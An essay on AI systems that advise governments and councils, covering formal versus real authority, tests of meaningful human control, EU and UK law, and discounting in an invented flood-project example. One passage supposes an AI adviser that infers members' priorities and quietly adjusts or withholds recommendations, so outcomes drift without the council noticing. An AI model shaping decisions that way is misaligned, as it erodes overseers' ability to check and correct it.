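# Who Holds the Final Say When an AI System Models the Options and People Choose Among Them

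## How an AI adviser and a deciding council work together

Governments, towns and companies have long relied on analysts to estimate the costs and benefits of proposed roads, laws and investments. Some now give part of that work to AI. An AI adviser is an AI system that analyses projects for a council and has no vote. A council is any group of people with the formal power to approve, change or reject a project, such as a national cabinet, a town council or a company board. The adviser usually combines a large language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to read and write documents) with calculation software and the organisation's own files.

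When an AI system advises a council, the council keeps formal authority, the recognised right to decide. It votes, and the adviser's analysis is one of several documents it considers. But the members may know little about a project beyond what they read in that analysis, so the council can have little effective authority, meaning actual control over the outcome. How far that happens depends a good deal on which parts of the work the AI system does.

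### The steps of a decision

In an invented example, a town's lower streets flood, and its council can pay for one of three projects: a wall along the river, a wetland upstream that holds water back, or moving residents to higher ground. All amounts are in millions, and the benefit is mostly avoided flood damage.

| Project | Cost | Benefit per year | Years of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 40 | 3.5 | 30 |
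| Wetland | 15 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Relocation | 60 | 3.5 | 60 |

The council can also do nothing and keep paying for repairs. Which project ranks first depends on assumptions, above all how much a benefit several decades away should count today.

The council begins by stating the problem, and the wording affects which options would solve it. Relocation would do a great deal to "keep residents safe from floods" but nothing to "keep the river out of the lower streets." The next step is to find options. Engineers might suggest the wall, an environmental group might suggest the wetland, and the finance office might ask what happens if the town does nothing. The alternatives that reach the council, including doing nothing, make up its option set.

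Estimating effects means predicting what each option would do. The wall's 3.5 million a year rests on estimates of how often the river will flood, how many houses the water will reach and what repairs cost. Comparing the options is a separate step, although the two often arrive in one document. It requires a judgement about what matters, as well as predictions that can prove right or wrong. A family's attachment to its street has no market price, so somebody has to decide how much it counts against a saving in flood damage.

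Choosing is the vote that commits the town's money. Carrying out the decision includes the contracts, the building work and later checks on whether the project works as intended.

Few decisions go through these six steps once and in order. If an estimate comes in above the budget, for example, the council may go back and look for a cheaper option. Even before AI, officials and consultants drafted the options and ran the figures, while council members read a summary and voted. An AI adviser therefore mostly takes over work that members had already delegated.

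### Four ways to divide the work

The AI adviser has the smallest role in decision support, where people propose the options and the adviser estimates their consequences. The town's engineers propose the wall, the wetland and relocation, the adviser supplies figures like those in the table, ideally with their uncertainty, and the council members debate which project they prefer.

The adviser may also rank the options. To do this it needs a rule, such as the largest benefit for the money spent, and whoever chose the rule has already done part of the comparing. If the council members then fund a project other than the top-ranked one, they override the adviser, which they could not do when it made no recommendation.

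A council can also leave the search for options to the AI system. The council states the problem, and the system devises alternatives and recommends one, called an AI-proposed plan. This might be a design that nobody in town had considered, such as a lower wall combined with a smaller wetland. The members can still approve, change or reject the plan, but if they reject it, they have no plan of their own unless their staff have kept working on one.

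In the last arrangement, the AI's plan goes ahead unless the council objects within a set time. Suppose the members split evenly on the wall, under the usual rule that a tied motion fails. If the council has to approve the wall, the motion to build fails and the wall isn't built. If it has to object, the motion to stop fails and the contractors start work, even though the members and their opinions are the same. A crowded agenda or cancelled meeting that prevents a vote has the same effect as a tie.

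| Step | AI estimates | AI also ranks | AI devises and recommends | AI's plan proceeds unless stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the problem | Council | Council | Council | Council |
| Finding options | Council and staff | Council and staff | AI | AI |
| Estimating effects | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Comparing | Council | AI, then council | AI, then council | AI |
| Choosing | Council | Council | Council | Council only if it objects in time |
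| Carrying out | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or automated systems |

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer deciding and acting alone. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) that a designer can automate four functions to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it.

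Real systems do not always fit one column. A cabinet might want a full recommendation on a routine regulation but only estimates on a new railway. Official descriptions also tend to be vague about the steps that distinguish the columns.

### The Cabinet AI Advisor in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in announcing an AI adviser for a national cabinet. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* quotes him extending the plan to the boards of all federal entities and government companies. The system the Cabinet launched on 2 September 2026 has a different name, the Cabinet AI Advisor, and consists of 32 specialised AI advisers.

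The official account of that meeting, the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, describes how the system analyses the programmes, policies and legislation that come before the Cabinet. The 32 advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject, relate it to practice in other countries and to national priorities, and present recommendations. They draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources", though the account does not identify who approves them. The system also follows up on decisions and their implementation around the clock. The National added that it connects new topics to relevant past Cabinet decisions and ends with a final recommendation on each subject.

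On this description, people still submit the subjects, so the system belongs in the column where the AI also ranks. This holds even when a ministry submits a single policy, because a recommendation to approve the policy ranks it above doing nothing, and a recommendation to amend it adds another option. In *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026), published by the Emirati outlet 24.ae, AI expert Sami Abdelnour said that such a system can analyse alternatives, test several scenarios and suggest measures against unwanted effects. If the Cabinet's AI advisers do all that, they also help search for options. Abdelnour, however, was speaking as an outside expert about what the technology can do.

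The adviser works in both the Cabinet and the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, which reviews policies, legislation and strategies from federal bodies and makes recommendations to the Cabinet. The council took its present name in April 2026, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026), a notice from the state news agency, WAM. Because the adviser works at both levels, a minister may receive one recommendation from the council and another from the adviser and mistake them for independent opinions, when both rest on the same analysis. It is not clear from the government's announcements whether it has guarded against this.

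At the September meeting the Cabinet also approved a separate system for issuing Cabinet decisions. The system uses the Cabinet AI Advisor and is supported by agentic AI, which carries out a series of tasks by itself instead of answering one question at a time. The Dubai Media Office gives its purpose as continuity of work and swift decision-making, "within a governed framework". How much the system can decide depends on that framework's rules. It might only draft the text of a decision after ministers have voted, which is clerical help, or it might issue a decision when no minister has objected by a deadline, which would belong in the last column of the table. The announcement does not make clear which of these, if either, the Cabinet approved, and nothing in it shows that the system issues decisions without ministers.

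The government claims that the adviser improves decision-making, speeds up the study of projects and raises the quality of output. Assurances that people stay in charge have come mostly from experts around the government. On 11 September, WAM (2026) reported that participants in a national programme for experts said the system would support ministers without replacing human judgement. One of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, also said that its growing role should come with clear frameworks for transparency, validation and accountability. Abdelnour said that people remain responsible for verifying the inputs, weighing the political and ethical side and answering for the final decision.

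None of these accounts gives the figures an outsider would need to check the claims. They include no count of how often ministers have overridden a recommendation, no record of errors in the analyses, and no evaluation comparing decisions made with and without the adviser. An override rate could hardly have existed on launch day, but the late November news, almost three months later, covered targets and partners and still included no such figures.

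That news concerned FedAI, a national platform for developing and running agentic AI in government. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reported that the Cabinet adopted it on 25 November 2026, together with a strategy for agentic AI across government. Two days later, 17 national and international partners joined. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) describes FedAI as enabling AI to manage tasks and government processes "with little human intervention". Gulf News' *UAE's next AI leap* lists among the strategy's targets cutting the time taken by government operations and strategy development by at least 50 per cent, and improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent. Verifying that improvement requires knowing how accurate the outputs were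 before, so the target may in time oblige the government to produce error figures.

FedAI is a platform for the whole administration, and the reports do not present it as a new power for the Cabinet's advisers. It is mainly for carrying out decisions. Together, though, the Emirati plans use AI systems for nearly every step around the vote, from the analysis before it to issuing, carrying out and monitoring the decision. This could help ministers. Abdelnour argues that running analyses side by side, instead of passing them from one team to the next, gives officials more time to discuss the options. The target of halving the time could also have the opposite effect, if ministers come under pressure to approve decisions as fast as the analyses arrive.

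The wording of the reports could also give readers quite different ideas of the same programme. The English texts mostly use the term "agentic" AI, which suggests a system that acts. The Arabic report in 24.ae uses a phrase closer to "assistant AI", and The National at one point described the November strategy as one for "assistive" AI.

### A minister in Albania and a director in Kazakhstan

An AI system's official title can be misleading. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI system called Diella a minister of state in the government that parliament approved on 18 September 2025, and gave it a role in public procurement, the buying of goods and works with public money. Diella began as a chatbot that helped citizens use the state's online portal. The post came with no ministry, staff or budget, and nobody named a person who would be legally responsible for its decisions, according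 to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. The opposition Democratic Party has taken the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court.

Thomas Erwin, a consultant at EY, best described Diella's function when he told Public Finance's *Machinery of government* (2026) that it "doesn't really have agency" and is "a decision support system for humans". The magazine also wrote that responsibilities for procurement had been gradually passing to Diella since September 2025, but later reporting makes that doubtful. El País (Uruguay) reports that the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found Diella's part in tenders still unclear almost a year after the appointment, and that the head of the procurement agency said the project was "still in development".

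In November 2026 Rama presented a new procurement model in which technology supports every step of the process but, he stressed in Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, people still make the decisions. In the same speech he said Diella would supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. Those tasks shape a tender well before an official picks the winner, since a specification can exclude a bidder. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, and, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, promised that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand.

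In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), an AI system with a vote, as an independent digital member of its board of directors. In Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), Nurlan Zhakupov, chairman of the fund's management board, said that "technology and people are starting to make decisions together". SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and draws on board documents going back to 2008. Marabai (2025), in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, reported that its vote would cover strategic, financial and governance matters. As officially described, SKAI is not an AI adviser, because an adviser by definition has no vote.

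A draft listing document on the website of HKEX, the Hong Kong exchange operator, describes SKAI's position more cautiously, stating that the fund's sole shareholder appointed it as an additional board member "on a pilot basis". The official account of SKAI's first meeting, on 17 October 2025, describes it doing an adviser's work and mentions no vote by it. According to that account, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that the fund's support for domestic producers had grown by 75 per cent in nine months, to purchases of 721 billion tenge, and forecast that the year's plan would be exceeded by a wide margin. The account also gives an odd figure for the year before, 414 contracts with 516 producers, which would need many producers to have shared contracts and may be a misprint. The account does not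 show whether SKAI or an editor produced the figure.

According to the listing document, six people sit on the board alongside SKAI. If all seven vote and a simple majority decides, SKAI's vote changes the result only when the other six split three to three. All six receive the figures SKAI reports before they vote.

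## What it means to hold the final say

A council can have formal authority over a decision, meaning the final say in law, while someone else effectively controls it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, described the same split inside companies and called effective control "real authority". In their example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp projects proposed by the company's divisions, all without anyone breaking a rule or losing a right.

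### Why a council accepts what it has not studied

Aghion and Tirole explain this with a mathematical model of a superior and a subordinate, who can stand for a council and its adviser. There are several possible projects, which all look alike at first. Doing nothing is worth zero, and at least one project would do real harm, so a council that knows nothing about the projects won't pick one. Both sides try to find out what the projects are worth. The council succeeds with probability E, which rises with its effort, and the adviser succeeds with probability e.

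If the council succeeds, it picks its favourite project, worth B. If only the adviser succeeds, it proposes the project that it ranks first, which is worth αB to the council on average. The number α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the aims of the two sides agree. If neither succeeds, the council builds nothing. Its expected payoff is therefore:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − the cost of studying

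The middle term covers the cases where the council knows nothing and accepts the adviser's proposal. Since α is above zero, that term is positive, and accepting beats both doing nothing and choosing blindly. The council therefore has no reason to overrule the adviser, although it could do so at any time.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the council learns enough to judge for itself in 20 per cent of decisions and the adviser does in 95 per cent. In every 100 decisions, the council then makes 20 on its own judgement, accepts the adviser's proposal in 76 (95 per cent of the other 80), and does nothing in the last 4. If the council's favourite project is worth 10 million to it and the adviser's is worth 8 million to it, accepting proposals it hasn't studied brings in about 8.1 million per decision, before the cost of studying. Refusing them all would bring in 2 million. So the council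 does well to accept, and the adviser has effective authority over about three-quarters of the decisions.

A better adviser makes this more likely. In the model, the gain from a little more study is proportional to (1 − αe)B. With the numbers above, a ten-percentage-point increase in the council's chance of being informed is worth 0.24 million per decision. If the adviser found the answer only half the time, the same extra study would be worth 0.6 million. As an adviser becomes more capable, or its aims come closer to the council's, the members have less reason to study the projects themselves.

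Aghion and Tirole identify other conditions that have the same effect. A superior who oversees too many activities has less time for each, and one who must decide quickly is more likely to approve without checking. Sharing the gains among several owners can also reduce study, because each hopes that another will do the reading. But if the first hours of reading take little effort and later ones take far more, several readers can learn more than one. A council of seven might therefore be better or worse informed than a mayor acting alone.

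In Aghion and Tirole's model, a human subordinate works harder when he expects his superior to leave his proposals alone. The superior gains this extra initiative by giving up control, and Aghion and Tirole even conclude that a well-designed firm overloads its managers somewhat to encourage it. An AI adviser doesn't reduce its effort when a council overrules it, so a council that stops checking its proposals saves time but gains no extra initiative, except perhaps from the people who maintain the system.

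The second feature is α, which measures how well the adviser's aims match the council's. The argument for accepting unstudied proposals depends on two assumptions, that the council knows roughly how close this match is and that even the adviser's favourite project would not hurt the council. Aghion and Tirole relax the second assumption in a footnote. Suppose one of the plausible projects would do harm, and the adviser can supply evidence that the council can verify. The council can then withhold approval until the adviser shows that its proposal is not the harmful one, which gives even an uninformed council some control. For example, members who could never design a flood wall can still demand proof that it won't push water into the next village.

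### Four tests of an effective final say

Votes alone are weak evidence of who had effective authority. For example, three town councils might use the same AI adviser, whose recommendations have all been right so far, meaning that its estimates were accurate and its ranking of the options fitted the council's aims. The careful council read each analysis closely enough to notice any serious mistake, and approved every recommendation because it found none. The hasty council read only the recommendations and also approved them all. The coin-tossing council rejected a recommendation whenever the coin landed tails.

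| Possible test | Careful council | Hasty council | Coin-tossing council |
|---|---|---|---|
| It often overrides the adviser | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| It has the power to refuse | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| It would have decided differently with different values | Passes | Usually fails | Fails |
| It would have decided differently had the advice been wrong | Passes | Fails | Passes only by luck |

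Overrides are the easiest of these to count, and some regulators treat a lack of them as a warning sign. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reports that under several guidance documents, decisions should count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. By that measure, only the careful council has a problem. Yet if the adviser were wrong in 5 cases out of 100, the coin-tossing council would on average stop two or three of the bad projects along with 47 or 48 of the good ones.

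A low override rate can even be a sign of a powerful council. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who counts overrulings has to correct for self-censorship, since a subordinate who knows that a project will fail may never propose it. An AI adviser that had learned from past votes that its council never moves families out of their homes might stop recommending relocation, and the overrides would disappear because the adviser was already following the council's preferences.

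The power to refuse is a minimum, since a council without it lacks even formal authority. But that power can exist only on paper. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a Polish example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Staff had the authority to change a category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes for fear of scrutiny from above.

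We get closer to what people usually mean by deciding if we ask what would have happened had the council's values been different. Suppose the members came to care more about keeping families in their homes. If they would then reject relocation and fund the wall, their values affect the outcome. The coin-tossing council fails this test because the coin lands the same way whatever the members care about. The hasty council usually fails too, but it could pass if the adviser inferred the members' priorities from earlier votes and adjusted its ranking to suit them. The outcomes would then follow the council's values although nobody had read the analysis. Residents might be happy with the results, but the adviser would be deciding how those values applied to each project, and the members wouldn't notice if it had misunderstood them.

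That is why the fourth test, whether the council would have decided differently if the advice had been wrong, is also needed. The coin-tossing council rejects some bad advice, but it would have rejected the same advice if it had been good. Members have an effective final say only if they reject advice because of what is wrong with it and accept it when nothing is wrong.

Under the last two tests, who holds the final say depends on cases that may never have arisen. The careful council and the hasty council have identical voting records, with no overrides and no bad projects. To tell them apart, an observer would have to ask members to explain an analysis or give them one with a planted mistake.

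No council would catch every mistake, and a mistake that leaves the choice unchanged hardly matters, so a fairer standard is that the members, with the staff and experts they actually have, would find most errors large enough to change the decision. Even this standard may be too demanding if the adviser forecasts floods better than any expert the town could hire. The council could then sensibly defer to it on how often the river will flood, and still judge for itself how much a family's attachment to its street should count. It would have an effective final say over how the projects compare, but only a formal one over the estimates, provided the adviser presents the two separately.

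### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers reached similar conditions by considering weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and diplomats called for "meaningful human control" over such weapons before anyone had worked out what it required. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and find that it still has no universally accepted definition.

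The most developed proposal comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first argue that a person's presence is not enough, since that person's whole task might be to press a button when a light comes on. They then set out two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

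Tracking means that a decision-making system, which includes the people as well as the machine, responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system's behaviour would have changed to match. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took this conditional form from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. They illustrate the difference between tracking and being right by coincidence with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake until someone discovered that it was detecting the snow in the background of most wolf pictures. A council has the same flaw if its members approve whatever looks thorough, because their record will be excellent for as long as the thorough-looking reports happen to be accurate.

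The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail when no single person understands all of this. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A town could have the same problem if the adviser's engineers knew that it handled extreme rainfall badly but the members responsible for the flood wall did not.

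Responsibility can also begin before the decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink. Similarly, a pilot who will depend on an automatic system has a duty to check beforehand that it will let him do what he ought to do, and its designers have a duty to make that check possible. By this reasoning, a council that cannot examine every recommendation should at least examine the adviser before relying on it.

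The coin-tossing council shows why the two conditions have to stay separate, since naming someone who will answer for a decision does not show that they controlled it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept the blame, because they knew they were relying on chance. The council is therefore responsible for every project it rejects, even though its decisions track nothing.

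Their account is also broader than a test of the council's final say, because it allows the system to track the reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers instead of the operator's. An AI adviser could follow the priorities of a prime minister's office very closely, and so be under meaningful human control, while the cabinet that voted on its recommendations controlled nothing. The council has the final say only if its own reasons determine the outcome.

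### The line between advice and decision in data protection and AI law

Lawmakers have faced the same problem in decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company or agency might try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision. To prevent this, the EU's data protection authorities said in guidance that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

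In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, the human decision-maker worked for a different company from the one that produced the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it replied that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a gap in the law would leave the applicant without an explanation. The credit agency wouldn't owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the score was calculated.

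By the same reasoning, the adviser's recommendation to a council would count as the decision whenever the members relied on it heavily enough. The EDPS takes a similar view in a paper that expressly offers no legal interpretation. It argues that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation using the system should presume that the system is operating autonomously and apply effective human oversight.

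The United Kingdom put the distinction into law in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets the government specify by regulation which cases qualify. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, wrote in 2020 that a decision does not escape the rules on automated decisions just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

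Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse it. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

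Hardly any of this applies when a council votes on a flood wall. Article 22 and its British successor protect people from decisions about them personally, but a vote to build a wall is not a decision about any one resident. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes the safety of water and electricity supplies, access to public benefits, and systems meant to influence how people vote in elections or referendums. It does not include comparing the costs and benefits of public projects or advising council members on how to vote. But if the town chose relocation and then used an AI system to decide which households qualified for assistance, both data protection law and the AI Act could apply to those later decisions.

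### Administrative law on who really decided

Older rules about public decision-making come closer to the council's situation, because judges developed them for officials who signed what their staff had prepared. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the American secretary of agriculture had set the maximum fees that livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. The agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, and had relied on conversations with his staff. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the person deciding must consider the evidence and the arguments. He allowed subordinates to collect, sift and analyse the evidence. Under this rule, a decision-maker could use an AI adviser's summary, but one who considered nothing except its recommendation would fail in that duty.

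The rule is narrow. The statute in *Morgan* required a "full hearing", and American courts do not normally demand one before an elected council votes on general policy. The rule is also hard to enforce. When the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the justices ruled that the secretary should not have had to testify about how he reached his decision. Without such testimony or some documentary trace, a court has little way to tell whether an official was careful or hasty.

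In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the English High Court quashed a housing minister's refusal to let a company extract gravel from farmland. The minister had explained that his policy was not to release such land if the agriculture minister opposed it. The court quashed the refusal because he had formally decided the case but had left the real decision to his colleague. The same reasoning might apply to an authority that announced it would approve only what its AI adviser recommended, though the practice would be much harder to detect if the authority didn't announce it.

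The English cases on planning officers' reports are the closest match. Councillors who decide planning applications usually rely on a report in which a council officer describes the proposal, sets out the relevant policies and recommends an outcome. In *Mansell v Tonbridge and Malling Borough Council* (2017), a neighbour challenged permission to replace a barn and a bungalow with four houses. He objected in particular to the officer's advice on the "fallback", meaning what the owner could build even if councillors refused permission. The Court of Appeal found nothing seriously wrong with the advice and dismissed the appeal.

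Lord Justice Lindblom restated the general principles in the case. Judges should read such reports with reasonable benevolence. If councillors followed the report's recommendation, a court can normally assume they relied on its advice. Their decision is unlawful only if the report materially misled them, nobody corrected the error before the vote, and they would or might have decided differently without the flawed advice. His examples of such errors were a significant mistake of fact, a misreading of planning policy, and a failure to address something on which councillors needed explicit advice.

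This is close to the fourth test, but judges apply it to the report instead of the council. They ask whether the advice was wrong in a way that could have changed the vote, not whether the members could have found the error. The reasoning does not depend on who wrote the first draft, so it would presumably cover a report that an AI adviser drafted and an officer submitted. However, the protection comes late, because someone outside the council has to discover the error and bring a claim, within six weeks in planning cases. Judges are also reluctant to interfere with matters of judgement, which include many of the assumptions in a cost-benefit analysis.

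### Green's objection to relying on human oversight

These legal rules assume that a person with the right duties and powers can do the job. Green's survey covers 23 laws and bills, eight guidance documents, and ten documents about risk-assessment tools in the United States. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He finds that almost none of the 41 are based on evidence that people can do what is required of them. In the research he reviews, people often follow wrong algorithmic advice, reject good advice, and give more weight to the factors the algorithm emphasises.

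His second objection, which would hold even if reviewers did somewhat better than that, is that a promise of human oversight reassures the public and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system that it should have improved or rejected. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for classifying job seekers by calling it objective and precise. When people raised concerns, the agency described it as merely a "second opinion" for staff to review. Green adds that oversight policies shift the blame for failures from the leaders who chose a system to the employees who operate it.

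Green finds the clearest contradiction in a criminal case, *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, provided that they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a tool can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so a tool that may not change any is not worth using. The same argument applies to councils. A council can keep the final say even when advice changes its decision, since otherwise it could never learn anything from an adviser. Keeping the final say depends on whether the members would have noticed if the advice had been bad.

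Green would keep people in these decisions, but he proposes moving the main safeguard to an earlier stage, before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. He suggests testing it with members of the public, then with the officials who will use it, and monitoring it after adoption. The public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the plan before adoption. His model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use and get the city council's approval.

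His criteria also affect how much an AI adviser should do. He argues that the more discretion a decision requires, the less suitable it is for an algorithm, and that machine learning may suit pure prediction but not decisions that balance predictions against other considerations. By this standard, the town's AI system could forecast floods and repair costs, but it should not rank the wall above relocation, or at least not without strong evidence that the ranking helped the council decide better.

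Green's evidence applies less well to councils. It comes largely from experiments, many with members of the public, and from studies of judges and police officers who deal with one person's case at a time. A council makes fewer and larger decisions, debates them as a group, and can send a report back. Some of Green's evidence is also mixed. One evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of its errors. But those staff were screening calls about particular children and could compare the algorithm's score with what the caller had reported. Council members considering a flood forecast for 2070 have no comparable information to check it against.

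Other scholars accept much of Green's diagnosis but draw different conclusions. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued that there are reasons to involve a person besides correcting errors, such as protecting dignity and making somebody responsible. A person who is poor at one of these tasks may still be good at another. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux proposed treating the human overseers with distrust and checking them with methods from democratic government, such as collective decisions and limited terms. A council already has both, although neither was designed with AI advice in mind.

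The EDPS paper agrees with Green that oversight cannot make up for a defective system and should be one safeguard among several. Unlike Green, it focuses on making oversight work, using four conditions from a 2024 study by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, the information to understand and evaluate the system's output, the freedom to overrule it, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they want to prevent harm. The law normally gives a council the means to intervene and the freedom to overrule. The council has the information it needs only if the adviser's analysis is open to inspection and someone on the council's side is able to inspect it.

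Good intentions can't be taken for granted in a public body, as an example from the EDPS shows. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent debt notices automatically. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued more than their accuracy. Council members who have promised voters a flood wall may be just as unwilling to look for mistakes in an analysis that recommends one.

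## What the AI's model of a project contains

An AI adviser needs a model of each project before it can recommend a flood wall. The model consists of the assumptions and calculations that turn facts about a river and a town into figures the council can compare. The usual method is cost-benefit analysis, which values a project's good and bad effects in money and compares the totals. Each part of the model involves both a factual question and a value judgement.

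| Part of the model | Factual question | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of effects | How much flood damage will each project prevent? | Which effects should count at all? |
| Baseline | What will floods cost if the town does nothing? | Should the town expect residents to protect their own houses? |
| Prices for effects with no market | What sum would families accept to leave their street? | Is that sum the right measure of their loss? |
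| Discount rate | How fast will incomes grow? | Should a benefit count for less just because it comes later? |
| Gains and losses to different people | Who lives in the lower streets, and what do they earn? | Should a pound count for more if it goes to a poor household? |
| Uncertainty | How likely is a flood that overtops the wall? | How much should the town pay to avoid a small chance of disaster? |

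The final figure for each project combines the answers in both columns, so a member who reads that relocation is worth 27.3 million more than it costs can't tell how much of that comes from river measurements and how much from somebody's view of what is fair.

### Discounting and ranking in the flood example

The town pays for each project at the start but collects the benefits over decades. To add them up, the model needs a discount rate, which lowers the value of a benefit for each year until it arrives. At 3.5 per cent, 1 million received in a year counts as about 966,000 today, and 1 million received in 60 years as about 127,000.

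For a project that brings the same benefit b every year for n years, the annuity formula gives the total in today's money:

present value = b × (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) / r

Here r is the discount rate as a decimal, 0.035. The wall brings 3.5 million a year for 30 years. Its present value is 3.5 × 18.39, or 64.4 million. Subtracting the cost of 40 million leaves a net present value of 24.4 million, and dividing by the cost instead gives a benefit-cost ratio of 1.61. The other projects work the same way (amounts in millions):

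| Project | Net present value at 3.5% | Benefit-cost ratio at 3.5% | Net present value at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | 27.3 | 1.46 | −3.4 |
| Wall | 24.4 | 1.61 | 8.2 |
| Wetland | 22.4 | 2.49 | 9.2 |

Relocation ranks first and the wetland last by net present value at a 3.5 per cent discount rate. The benefit-cost ratio reverses the order. At 6 per cent, relocation's costs exceed its benefits, and the wetland ranks first on both measures. The river, the houses and the building costs are the same in every column, so whoever sets the rate and the criterion has largely chosen the project before the council votes.

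Relocation has the highest net present value at discount rates below about 3.8 per cent, the wall between about 3.8 and 5.3 per cent, and the wetland above that.

The right criterion depends on what else the town could do with its money. Net present value suits a town that can afford any of the three projects and has no better use for the rest of its money. But choosing relocation over the wetland means spending an extra 45 million for extra benefits worth 49.9 million, or about 1.11 million for each million spent. If a new school would produce more benefit per million than that, the town does better to build the wetland and the school, and the ratio is the more useful guide. A model of the three flood projects can't be used to make that comparison because it contains no information about schools. In Britain, officials may rely too much on the ratio. Stakeholders complained of an over-emphasis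 on it, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), a review of the government's manual for appraising public projects.

Other assumptions can change the ranking just as easily. The next table shows net present values, in millions, at a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, with one assumption changed at a time.

| Change | Relocation | Wall | Wetland |
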